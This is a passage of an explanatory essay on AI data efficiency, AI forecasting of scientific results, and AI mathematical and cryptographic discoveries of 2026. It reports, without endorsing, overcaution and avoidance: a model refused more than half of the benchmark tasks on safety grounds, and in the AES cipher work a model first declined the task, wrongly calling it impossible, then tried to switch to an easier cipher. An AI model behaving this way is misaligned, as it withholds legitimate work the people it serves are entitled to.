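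The data saving is 16-fold when measured by scores on test questions instead of loss. That figure is less certain, because ordinary models improve slowly in this range, and a difference of one percentage point in the average score would change it to about 13 or 19. Even the best system got only 49 percent right on ARC-Easy, a set of easy multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent. A twelve-year-old who has heard a similar number of words would surely do better, though the child has also seen and handled things.

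### Practice inside a learned world

A program that acts, and doesn't only predict text, can also save data by practising inside a learned model of its surroundings.

EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 steps in each game, or about two hours of play. Before each move, the program picks a few candidate actions, uses its model to predict where they would lead, and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved model to find better moves than the ones it made. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its mean score across the games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. The mean is higher because a few games had very large scores.

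The tester had also practised each game for about two hours, so the program learned more efficiently per hour of practice in at least half of the games, even though only the tester already knew what ladders and monsters were. Such knowledge helps most in games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time to find one, and the program still did badly in some of these.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. The task takes thousands of decisions in a row, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. The program learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, with their keystrokes and mouse movements, then practised by trial and error entirely inside the simulation. In the real game, it found diamonds and did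 much better than earlier programs that had used 100 times more data. In another test, it had keystrokes for only 100 of the 2,500 hours and still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of its own actions. Recording keystrokes takes special software, so learning mostly from video without them could make far more video useful for training.

Byrnes would include this imagined practice when comparing machines with people. When a commenter asked whether people might also practise unconsciously, many times faster than in real life, Byrnes replied that he didn't find this plausible. If he is right, EfficientZero V2 matches people in hours of real play but needs more practice in total.

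A simulation learned from recordings can be wrong about situations the recordings don't show, and a program that practises in it will then learn the wrong behaviour. The behaviour of patients or customers is much harder to simulate than Atari or Minecraft, which have fixed rules that a program can learn from a modest sample.

### Text that nobody wrote

For language models, the nearest equivalent of imagined practice is synthetic text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Stanford experiments, used a stronger model to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Training on the originals and the rewrites together cut the data needed by a factor of 1.48. The factor rose to 1.80 when the stronger model instead inserted passages explaining how each part of a document leads to the next. These gains came on top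 of those from ensembles.

However, the stronger model had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, and its rewrites may have passed some of that knowledge to the smaller model. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gain, because a model five times larger, and so closer in ability to the stronger model, gained even more.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided the problem by training the generator on the same text. They searched their collection for pairs of documents on related subjects, trained a model to write one of each pair given the other, and used it to produce new documents. Given a question about good coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on both the real and the synthetic documents.

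With 10 billion tokens of real text, adding synthetic documents raised the average score on question-answering tests by 2.3 points over repeating the real text. A model with 20 times as much real text gained 5.5 points, so the synthetic documents provided 42 percent of that gain. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, as they often do, this is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much real text. In a larger experiment, the synthetic documents provided 48 percent of the gain from having roughly ten times as much real text, which is equivalent to about three times as much. In the smaller experiment, 15 percent of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2 percent of the real ones. In the larger experiment, 9 percent of the synthetic documents did.

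The training material in Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, consists of sequences of grids and contains no language. Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, and each cell is in one of ten states. A rule determines each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbours, and every sequence uses a different, randomly chosen rule. To predict the next grid, a model must infer the rule from the earlier ones. The team used an ordinary file-compression program to judge how predictable each sequence was and discarded the simplest ones.

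Models trained on 164 million tokens of grids before ordinary text reached a given loss with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens in total. The grids worked better as a warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of real text. The models probably gained a better prior, a tendency to infer the rule behind a sequence. This method saves computing as well as data, but it improved reasoning only slightly. With 32 attempts at each problem, one model's score on school mathematics rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

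### What remains of a thousandfold saving

Most of these methods use more computing to make up for having less data. Ensembles train many models on the same text, EfficientZero V2 searches ahead before each move, and producing synthetic text requires running a model. The exceptions, such as stronger weight decay, the grids and the improvements in the one-hour contest, need little extra computing, but so far they have reduced the data needed several-fold at most.

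The largest saving in the contest, 12.9-fold, would have to grow 78-fold to reach a thousand. Adding the best results from rewritten text and grids might bring it to 37-fold if all three gains multiplied in full, which nobody has tested. That would still be 27 times short of a thousand-fold saving, and 2,700 times short of the 100,000-fold difference between the number of words that models and people take in.

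More computing alone is unlikely to make up the difference. If each further saving multiplied the cost by as much as the step from the $12 model to the $4,200 ensemble, a thousandfold data saving on 100 million tokens would cost about $30 trillion. That estimate may be too low, because Kim and colleagues' curves level off, and their recipe would reduce the data needed by only 5.17-fold even with infinite spending.

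Better ideas require far fewer resources, but the easy ones may run out. In the one-hour division of the contest, the data saving rose from 3.9-fold to 4.9-fold in the first week, then took nearly eight more weeks to reach 6.1-fold. A thousandfold saving in language data would probably need a different kind of learner from any in these experiments, whether people or AI systems invent it.

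## Tests of inference from more data than a person can read

Language models need far more text than people do to learn a subject, but their training includes more text on it than any expert has read. Several studies have tested whether this lets them draw conclusions that experts miss. The best known, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues' *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), introduced a test called BrainBench. The team took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a false version of each, changing the result but keeping the background and methods. For example, "increases" might become "decreases", or two brain regions might swap roles.

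The task was to pick the real abstract of two, so guessing would score 50 percent. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4 percent of the time, or 66.2 percent on the fifth of answers for which they rated their own expertise highest. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 percent, and each scored higher than the experts.

The team calculated how predictable each version was to each model and took the more predictable one as the model's answer, so the models did not reason about the choice. Speed and long chains of thought therefore can't explain the result. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that neuroscience results depend on many faint signals scattered across subfields, which is where extra data should help most. They trained one of the small models on another 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience journals, which would take a person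 about 22 years to read at eight hours a day, and its score rose by 3 points. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backwards text also did very well on BrainBench, so the skill doesn't seem to require reading as people do.

One reason for caution is that scientists write abstracts after they know the result. The opening sentences may hint at the ending, and a model trained to predict scientific prose could pick up hints that people miss. A scientist planning an experiment has no such text to work from. When the models saw only the altered sentences, they did much worse, which could mean that they had been inferring results from the methods or that they had been using hints in the background.

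### Predicting experiments from their plans

Later tests mostly replaced the abstract with a description of the experiment or idea, and the models' lead over experts became much less clear. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) took 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and experts about 20 percent. The experts were better at judging which results they could predict. They scored about 5 percent on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models scored about 20 percent whatever rating they gave. This makes the experts' predictions more useful than their average suggests, because a laboratory that wants to skip some experiments needs to know which predictions it can trust.

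Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points, while facts the models chose themselves often lowered it. The models had presumably read much of the relevant literature but were bad at picking out the parts that mattered. The models in this test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, despite its broad training. After further training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, and with a tool for finding related papers, it chose correctly in 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4 percent and panels of five researchers scored 48.9 percent,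 a difference of only seven pairs that could be due to chance. Using the best researcher on each topic, chosen in hindsight, would have raised the human score to 60 percent.

Models have done well at predicting how people answer surveys. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

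The newest studies test current models, but compare their results with chance or simple rules and not with scientists. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 116 ranking tasks in *Science Prediction Universe*, such as putting 13 versions of a chemical reaction in order of yield. For each task, the agents had up to eight hours, a graphics chip and monitored web access. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, but refused more than half of them on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed them all and scored 0.431. In a typical run, 64 percent of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 percent for random rankings. The team selected tasks partly for difficulty, judged mainly by Astra's scores in trial runs, so these figures may be lower than they would be for a random sample of experiments.

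Running Astra at its highest effort took nearly five times as long and did not improve its rankings. The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared assumptions, in particular that a result rises or falls steadily with some property of the ingredients. The models' knowledge was also much more useful for some questions than for others. On one unpublished set of battery electrolytes, all thirteen combinations of model and settings scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking the liquids by conductivity. When they ranked mostly the same liquids by the range of voltages each can withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07.

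Models were better at predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 269 proposed changes to programs. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variance in outcomes. The team estimated that choosing the model's favourite from a large number of ideas would give about 70 percent of the gain from the best one. Longer reasoning did help here, since the model's predictions accounted for only 35 percent of the variance at its lowest reasoning setting.

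In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of the effects. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict, which the older models in SciPredict could not do.

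### Patterns in photographs, records and writing

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained an image-recognition program on photographs of the retinas of about 284,000 patients. Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the program could tell which was which about 97 percent of the time. It also estimated patients' ages to within 3.3 years on average.

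The doctors had never had a reason to look, since they already know their patients' sex, and no one had trained them on thousands of labelled photographs. The study therefore found a pattern that people had missed, but it doesn't show whether people could learn to see it.

Some medical patterns appear only across more patients than one doctor can see. The model Delphi-2M, described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), processes a person's medical history somewhat as a language model processes text, and predicts which illnesses will come next and when. Researchers trained it on the records of 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. A doctor who saw 2,000 new patients a year would need 200 years to see that many. The researchers then tested the model, without adjusting it, on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark.

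Delphi-2M predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, up to twenty years ahead, about as accurately as existing models that each cover a single disease. So its advantage over those models is breadth more than accuracy. The comparison was with other statistical models and doesn't measure how well a doctor would do with the same records.

Language models can also infer a good deal about people from what they write. In studies since 2023, researchers have given models ordinary forum posts whose writers had not stated their age, home town or occupation, and the models often guessed these correctly. Training on a wide range of text helps, because a passing remark about a local traffic rule identifies a city only to someone who knows the rule. In other studies, models have linked anonymous accounts to named ones belonging to the same person. But in some of this work, the researchers scored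 the model against answers from careful human readers. Such a test can show that a model matches people far more quickly and cheaply, but not that it notices what they would miss.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The clearest case of extra information helping little is a sociology prediction challenge whose results appeared in 2020. Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave research teams data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. The data included nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

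The organisers compared predictions from 160 teams with those of a simple formula that used four variables, three about the mother and one earlier measure related to the outcome. The best entries did little better than the formula, explaining about 20 percent of the variance in grades and in material hardship and only about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. As with the agents that ranked experiments, the teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth.

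To see what more data could have changed, we can divide the variance of an outcome into three parts. One depends on things in the records, another on things that nobody recorded, and the last on chance. The highest share of the variance that any learner can explain is then

R²_max = V_recorded / (V_recorded + V_unrecorded + V_chance).

The other two parts make up the irreducible error. Suppose the three parts are 30, 40 and 30 percent. Records of a million more families would bring a learner closer to 30 percent but not past it. Measuring the missing things could raise the limit to 70 percent at most.

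Nobody knows the real proportions for the Fragile Families outcomes. The teams may also have been well below the limit, because they could train on only half of the families and so had about six times as many variables as families. With so few examples, it is hard to tell a useful variable from one that fits by chance. The challenge is good evidence that recording more about each family helped little, but it didn't test whether a thousand times more families would help. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families at length, they found some causes that the survey had missed and events that happened after the child was nine.

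People and machines can both fail at a prediction because the information they need is missing. Companies often test two versions of a web page by showing each to a random half of their visitors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that experts who looked at both versions picked the winner 48.5 percent of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of 50 right. Experts and models tended to agree on which page ought to win, but a page's appearance doesn't contain enough information to determine which one will.

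The results used to score forecasts can also be noisy. Each of Vivalt's trials measured an effect on a limited number of people, so the published results contain sampling error that no forecaster could predict. The average squared error of the forecasts was 0.021, and fell to 0.015 once Vivalt subtracted this noise where the papers gave enough information.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Some systems are hard to predict even though chance plays almost no part in them. The atmosphere follows well-known physical laws, but it is chaotic, which means that small errors in the description of its present state grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every T days, a forecast stays useful for

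T × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error) days.

If forecast errors double every day and a half, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely would add five days to the forecast, and a thousand times more precisely would add 15. The real gain is probably smaller. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in precision adds less time than the last. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold improvement would extend forecasts by up to five days, and that day-to-day weather becomes unpredictable after roughly two weeks whatever we do.

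Weather forecasts have been getting closer to the limit of how far ahead daily weather can be predicted, gaining about one day per decade. Since 2023, programs trained on some forty years of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts with far less computing. More data and better learning programs can therefore still improve next week's forecast, but neither is likely to give a useful forecast of rain on a particular day next year.

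### AI forecasters and the best human ones

Elections, wars and prices are even harder to predict, because nobody has equations that describe them. The usual human standard on such questions is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of assigning accurate probabilities to world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

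ForecastBench has two types of question. "Dataset" questions ask, for example, whether a published economic figure will rise, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. The institute thinks these questions may suit machines because answering them mostly means looking up data and past frequencies. "Market" questions come from forecasting and betting sites and more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led on these in April, by 80.3 points to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them.

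Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on newer questions, and it agrees that these estimates become less reliable with time. Dominus (2026) argued in *The Copier Line* that a system could look nearly as good as the best humans on market questions just by copying the market price. Entrants see the current price when they answer, and none of the 527 entries on the leaderboard had reliably beaten it, nor had the superforecasters.

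Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the first problem by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, contains the latest scores. Each score below is the bot team's average per question against the professionals, so zero means a draw.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
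| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to tell apart from chance. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. An AI won another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Cup, for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The best machines and the best people seem about level. The clearest gain from AI so far is convenience. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

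It may be hard to show a large lead on such questions even if one exists. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the best possible estimate, given everything anyone could find out, is p, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²,

where lower is better. For an event with a 30 percent chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 40 percent expects 0.22. The second forecaster is off by a third of the true probability but scores only 5 percent worse. No forecaster could score a thousand times better than 0.22 on such questions, however much it had read.

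### Memorised answers and mistaken causes

A model that has seen a result in its training data can appear to have inferred it. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the BrainBench abstracts and found none. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items, and it still beat the experts. Vivalt used only papers whose results first appeared after each model's training data ended. She excluded studies whose results had been publicised earlier, and models did recognise some of those results. Tu and colleagues included 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments. Twelve of the thirteen combinations of model and settings still ranked those results better than chance, so memory can't fully explain the models' performance.

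A correct prediction can also rest on a mistaken idea of what causes what. In the 1990s, researchers trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one program learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients would have died. More records from the same hospitals would only have strengthened the statistical support for the rule.

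Delphi-2M is open to the same mistake. It learned from what happened to people under the care they received, and the researchers found biases in its predictions that came from the training data. It can estimate who will fall ill without identifying a treatment that would prevent the illness. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the open questions for AI forecasters. Even an accurate forecast might not describe an effect of the election, because a weak economy could cause both the victory and the crash.

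Vivalt's findings are more encouraging on this point. Nearly all the results the models predicted came from randomised trials, which measure effects and not only correlations. The models could presumably predict them because they had read about many earlier trials. Where nobody has run a comparable experiment, reading as widely may give a model little more than correlations.

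## Case reports: machine discoveries of 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several questions in mathematics and cryptography that experts had failed to answer for years. Researchers in these fields can often check an answer without an experiment. People involved in the work have described how some of the answers were found, and their accounts help us judge whether the systems succeeded by thinking more in the available time, by knowing more, or by learning more from little evidence. These judgments are inferences, because a case report has no control group.

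### A tool from another field

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent approaches 1 even for the best arrangements. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, with a fixed δ above zero. The number theorist Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

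Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, and each way gives another direction in which grid points lie the same distance apart. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of more complicated number systems, whose elements take more and more whole numbers to specify as the sequence goes on. Algebraic number theorists had already proved that suitable sequences exist.

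OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it disproved the unit distance conjecture without human help. Nine mathematicians later explained, simplified and commented on the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom lists four things a human would have needed to find it: to spend a lot of time on the problem, to try seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, to think other number systems were worth exploring, and to know the relevant number theory. The first three involve spending time on something that will probably fail, which is easier when time is plentiful.

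Sawin explains why the third was so unlikely. The natural first step is to pick one new number system and use more and more of its points. Every such system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a whole sequence of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using increasingly complicated number systems, but he found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. He suspects that AI systems can continue such attempts for longer without being overwhelmed.

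Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the nine could have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had been brought together to look for one and had spent as long on it as they later spent on the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. The case resembles Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge, where the pieces exist but no one has put them together. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, likewise says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model invented nothing fundamentally new.

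Timothy Gowers credits both the model's encyclopaedic knowledge and its freedom to spend time on unlikely ideas. He also suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose experts could reconstruct it in time t if they were given the right hints, and the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long. The difficulty is then roughly

2^k + t,

because experts without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Each missing bit doubles the search, so a thousand times more thinking makes up for only about ten bits of hints. Gowers guesses that this proof needed few hints, the first being to look for a counterexample, and that the best-known proof on a related Erdős problem would have needed considerably more. He did not expect AI to stay limited to problems of the first kind.

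### Old tools that experts already knew

Breadth of knowledge explains less about an October result in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map takes about n³. Decades of work had barely improved on either, and theorists had adopted the hypothesis that nobody could lower the exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

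For a billion numbers, the new exponent alone saves less than 2 percent of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead outweighs that saving. The result matters because theorists had linked many other problems to these two. Some of those links now give faster algorithms for the other problems, and others no longer count as evidence that a problem is hard.

Claude discovered the central algorithm. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying large tables of numbers, which uses an algebraic identity published in 1981. The method breaks a multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones. The new algorithm is for problems that require only some of the entries in the final table, so it skips every branch that contributes only to unneeded entries.

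The 1981 identity has a structure that makes the skipping worthwhile. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They knew the literature well, and the previous fastest algorithm for shortest paths had used another method from the same 1982 paper. Claude may have succeeded by trying more identities, which would be an advantage in time, or by seeing what was special about this one, which would be closer to what Bostrom calls quality. The published algorithm fits both explanations. The two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

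### A billion tokens in a week

Two results in cryptography have better records of the effort involved. HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message is authentic) designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and verify a better attack.

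The attack cuts the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. This takes less than four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not shown whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model reviewed the literature, ran calculations and exchanged messages. Running more than one copy helped, because one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible while another found a way to make it work.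 The Anthropic researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the project. The model's contribution was to search thoroughly in a direction that existing papers had already identified.

The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The version the researchers studied scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers test weakened versions with fewer rounds. The model sped up the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical because it requires encrypting 2^105 chosen messages.

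The model wrote a billion tokens in about a week. Someone reading for eight hours a day would need about 17 years to read that much. At 80 tokens a second, a typical speed for leading models, writing it in a week would take at least 20 copies working at once. The model's advantage therefore came largely from the amount of thinking it did, spread over parallel copies. Other results have taken far fewer tokens. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude used 31 million tokens to find a new bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed.

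The work on AES also gives some reason to doubt that machines are naturally persistent. At first the model declined to attempt the problem, replying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher had to tell it to look for new ideas, and later stopped it from switching to an easier cipher. These messages contained no cryptography, but the model would probably have given up without them.

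Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The whole project took about five weeks, so even an infinitely fast model would have shortened it by only a fifth.

### Short ciphers and false solutions

If quick learning from little evidence produced any of these discoveries, the best candidates are old secret messages, where the solver has only a short text to work with. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much text a solver needs. The shortest message that can be expected to have a single readable solution has about

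n = H/R

letters, where H is the information in the key, in bits, and R is the redundancy of the language, in bits per letter. If each letter of the alphabet stands for another, there are about 2^88 possible keys. A letter could carry 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about one, so R is 3.7 and the solver needs about 24 letters. Redundancy helps only a solver who knows the language, so this is another case where a good prior replaces data.

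In October, Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra a coded military briefing that one of Napoleon's generals received in 1809. The only source was a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours. These tasks normally require different specialists, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model learned the code from one document, but human codebreakers also work from single documents. Its clearer advantages were that it had both skills and could test many guesses quickly. Code-breakers call AI a turning point, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), though some have mixed feelings because AI now solves long-unsolved puzzles too easily.

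The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. He says this fits his view that AI is good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing. But one of his readers posted a link to a claimed refutation of the solution.

The cipher is only two lines long, and a fast search can mislead on a text this short. By Shannon's reasoning, a message of n letters has roughly 2^(H − nR) readable but false solutions, where H is the key's entropy in bits and R is the language's redundancy in bits per letter. With a 200-bit key, 40 letters and an R of 3.7, that is 2^52, or more than four million billion. A solver that tests more keys will find more of these, but it can't tell which solution the writer intended without further evidence, such as a second message enciphered with the same key.

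### A formula without an explanation

None of the three advantages clearly explains the disproof of the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another using formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

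In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it can't be reversed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker on the day of the announcement.

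Anyone can check the formula in a few minutes, but Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find it. The map consists of three polynomials of degree at most seven, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Its Jacobian determinant could be a polynomial of degree 18 in three variables, so 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for it to be constant. A solver that tried formulas at random would gain little from running a thousand times faster.

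Tao gives a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. If the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's two roots, small changes don't mix them up, so the multiplication can be reversed locally. The final step restricts the inputs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

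If Claude found the formula by seeing such a structure, this would be the best example here of quality. It might instead have combined known constructions and tested the results, in which case the discovery would owe more to knowledge and time. We can't tell which happened from an explanation that people found later.

### The failures nobody publishes

Wood warns that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. Her colleague Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems. A system that solves one famous problem in 500 would produce two impressive papers from a list of 1,000, and readers who saw only those papers could easily think it solves such problems reliably.

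It is also hard to tell how much of a discovery came from knowledge and how much from thinking, because companies reveal so little about their internal models. OpenAI says the model behind the unit distance proof was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. To separate the effects of knowledge and thinking, a researcher would need to vary the training text while holding the amount of reasoning fixed, and then do the reverse.

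Persistence is also more valuable in these fields than elsewhere because ideas can be checked quickly. Suppose one idea in a thousand is right. If each takes a minute to check, a computer can check them all in about 17 hours. If each is a drug that needs a one-year trial, testing them one after another takes a thousand years, and testing them all at once requires a thousand groups of patients.

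## Forecasting models that combine speed, learning and data

Forecasting when AI will far exceed people requires combining several advantages into one measure of progress. Many forecasters use effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method trains the same model with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold with the same chips. Forecasters then have to estimate how much more capable a tenfold rise makes AI.

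Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the comparison with slow companies, estimates the gains from more effective compute in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He guesses that once AI systems match the best professionals, each tenfold increase gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession. That improvement would move the 20th best software engineer to first place. For a system already in first place, he compares this to picking the best engineer from 20 Earths.

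| Rise in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 1.25-fold | 20-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 27-fold | 2-fold | 8,000-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 730-fold | 3.8-fold | 64 million-fold |

A thousandfold rise in effective compute makes the system only about twice as fast. With 27 times as many copies, it does about 53 times as much work in total. The improvement in quality would move the 8,000th best engineer to first place. Ratios between ranks, like ratios between IQ scores, aren't meaningful, so the three figures can't be combined into a single "times smarter" number.

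Greenblatt's median guess is that a company would gain a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over its research. He imagines the company starting with 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth best human AI researcher, and ending with 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. Direct speed accounts for a factor of five in the initial 50. The rest comes from working around the clock, coordinating better, and adjusting how much computing each task gets. If the later gain is all direct speed, the copies end the year thinking roughly 19 times faster than people.

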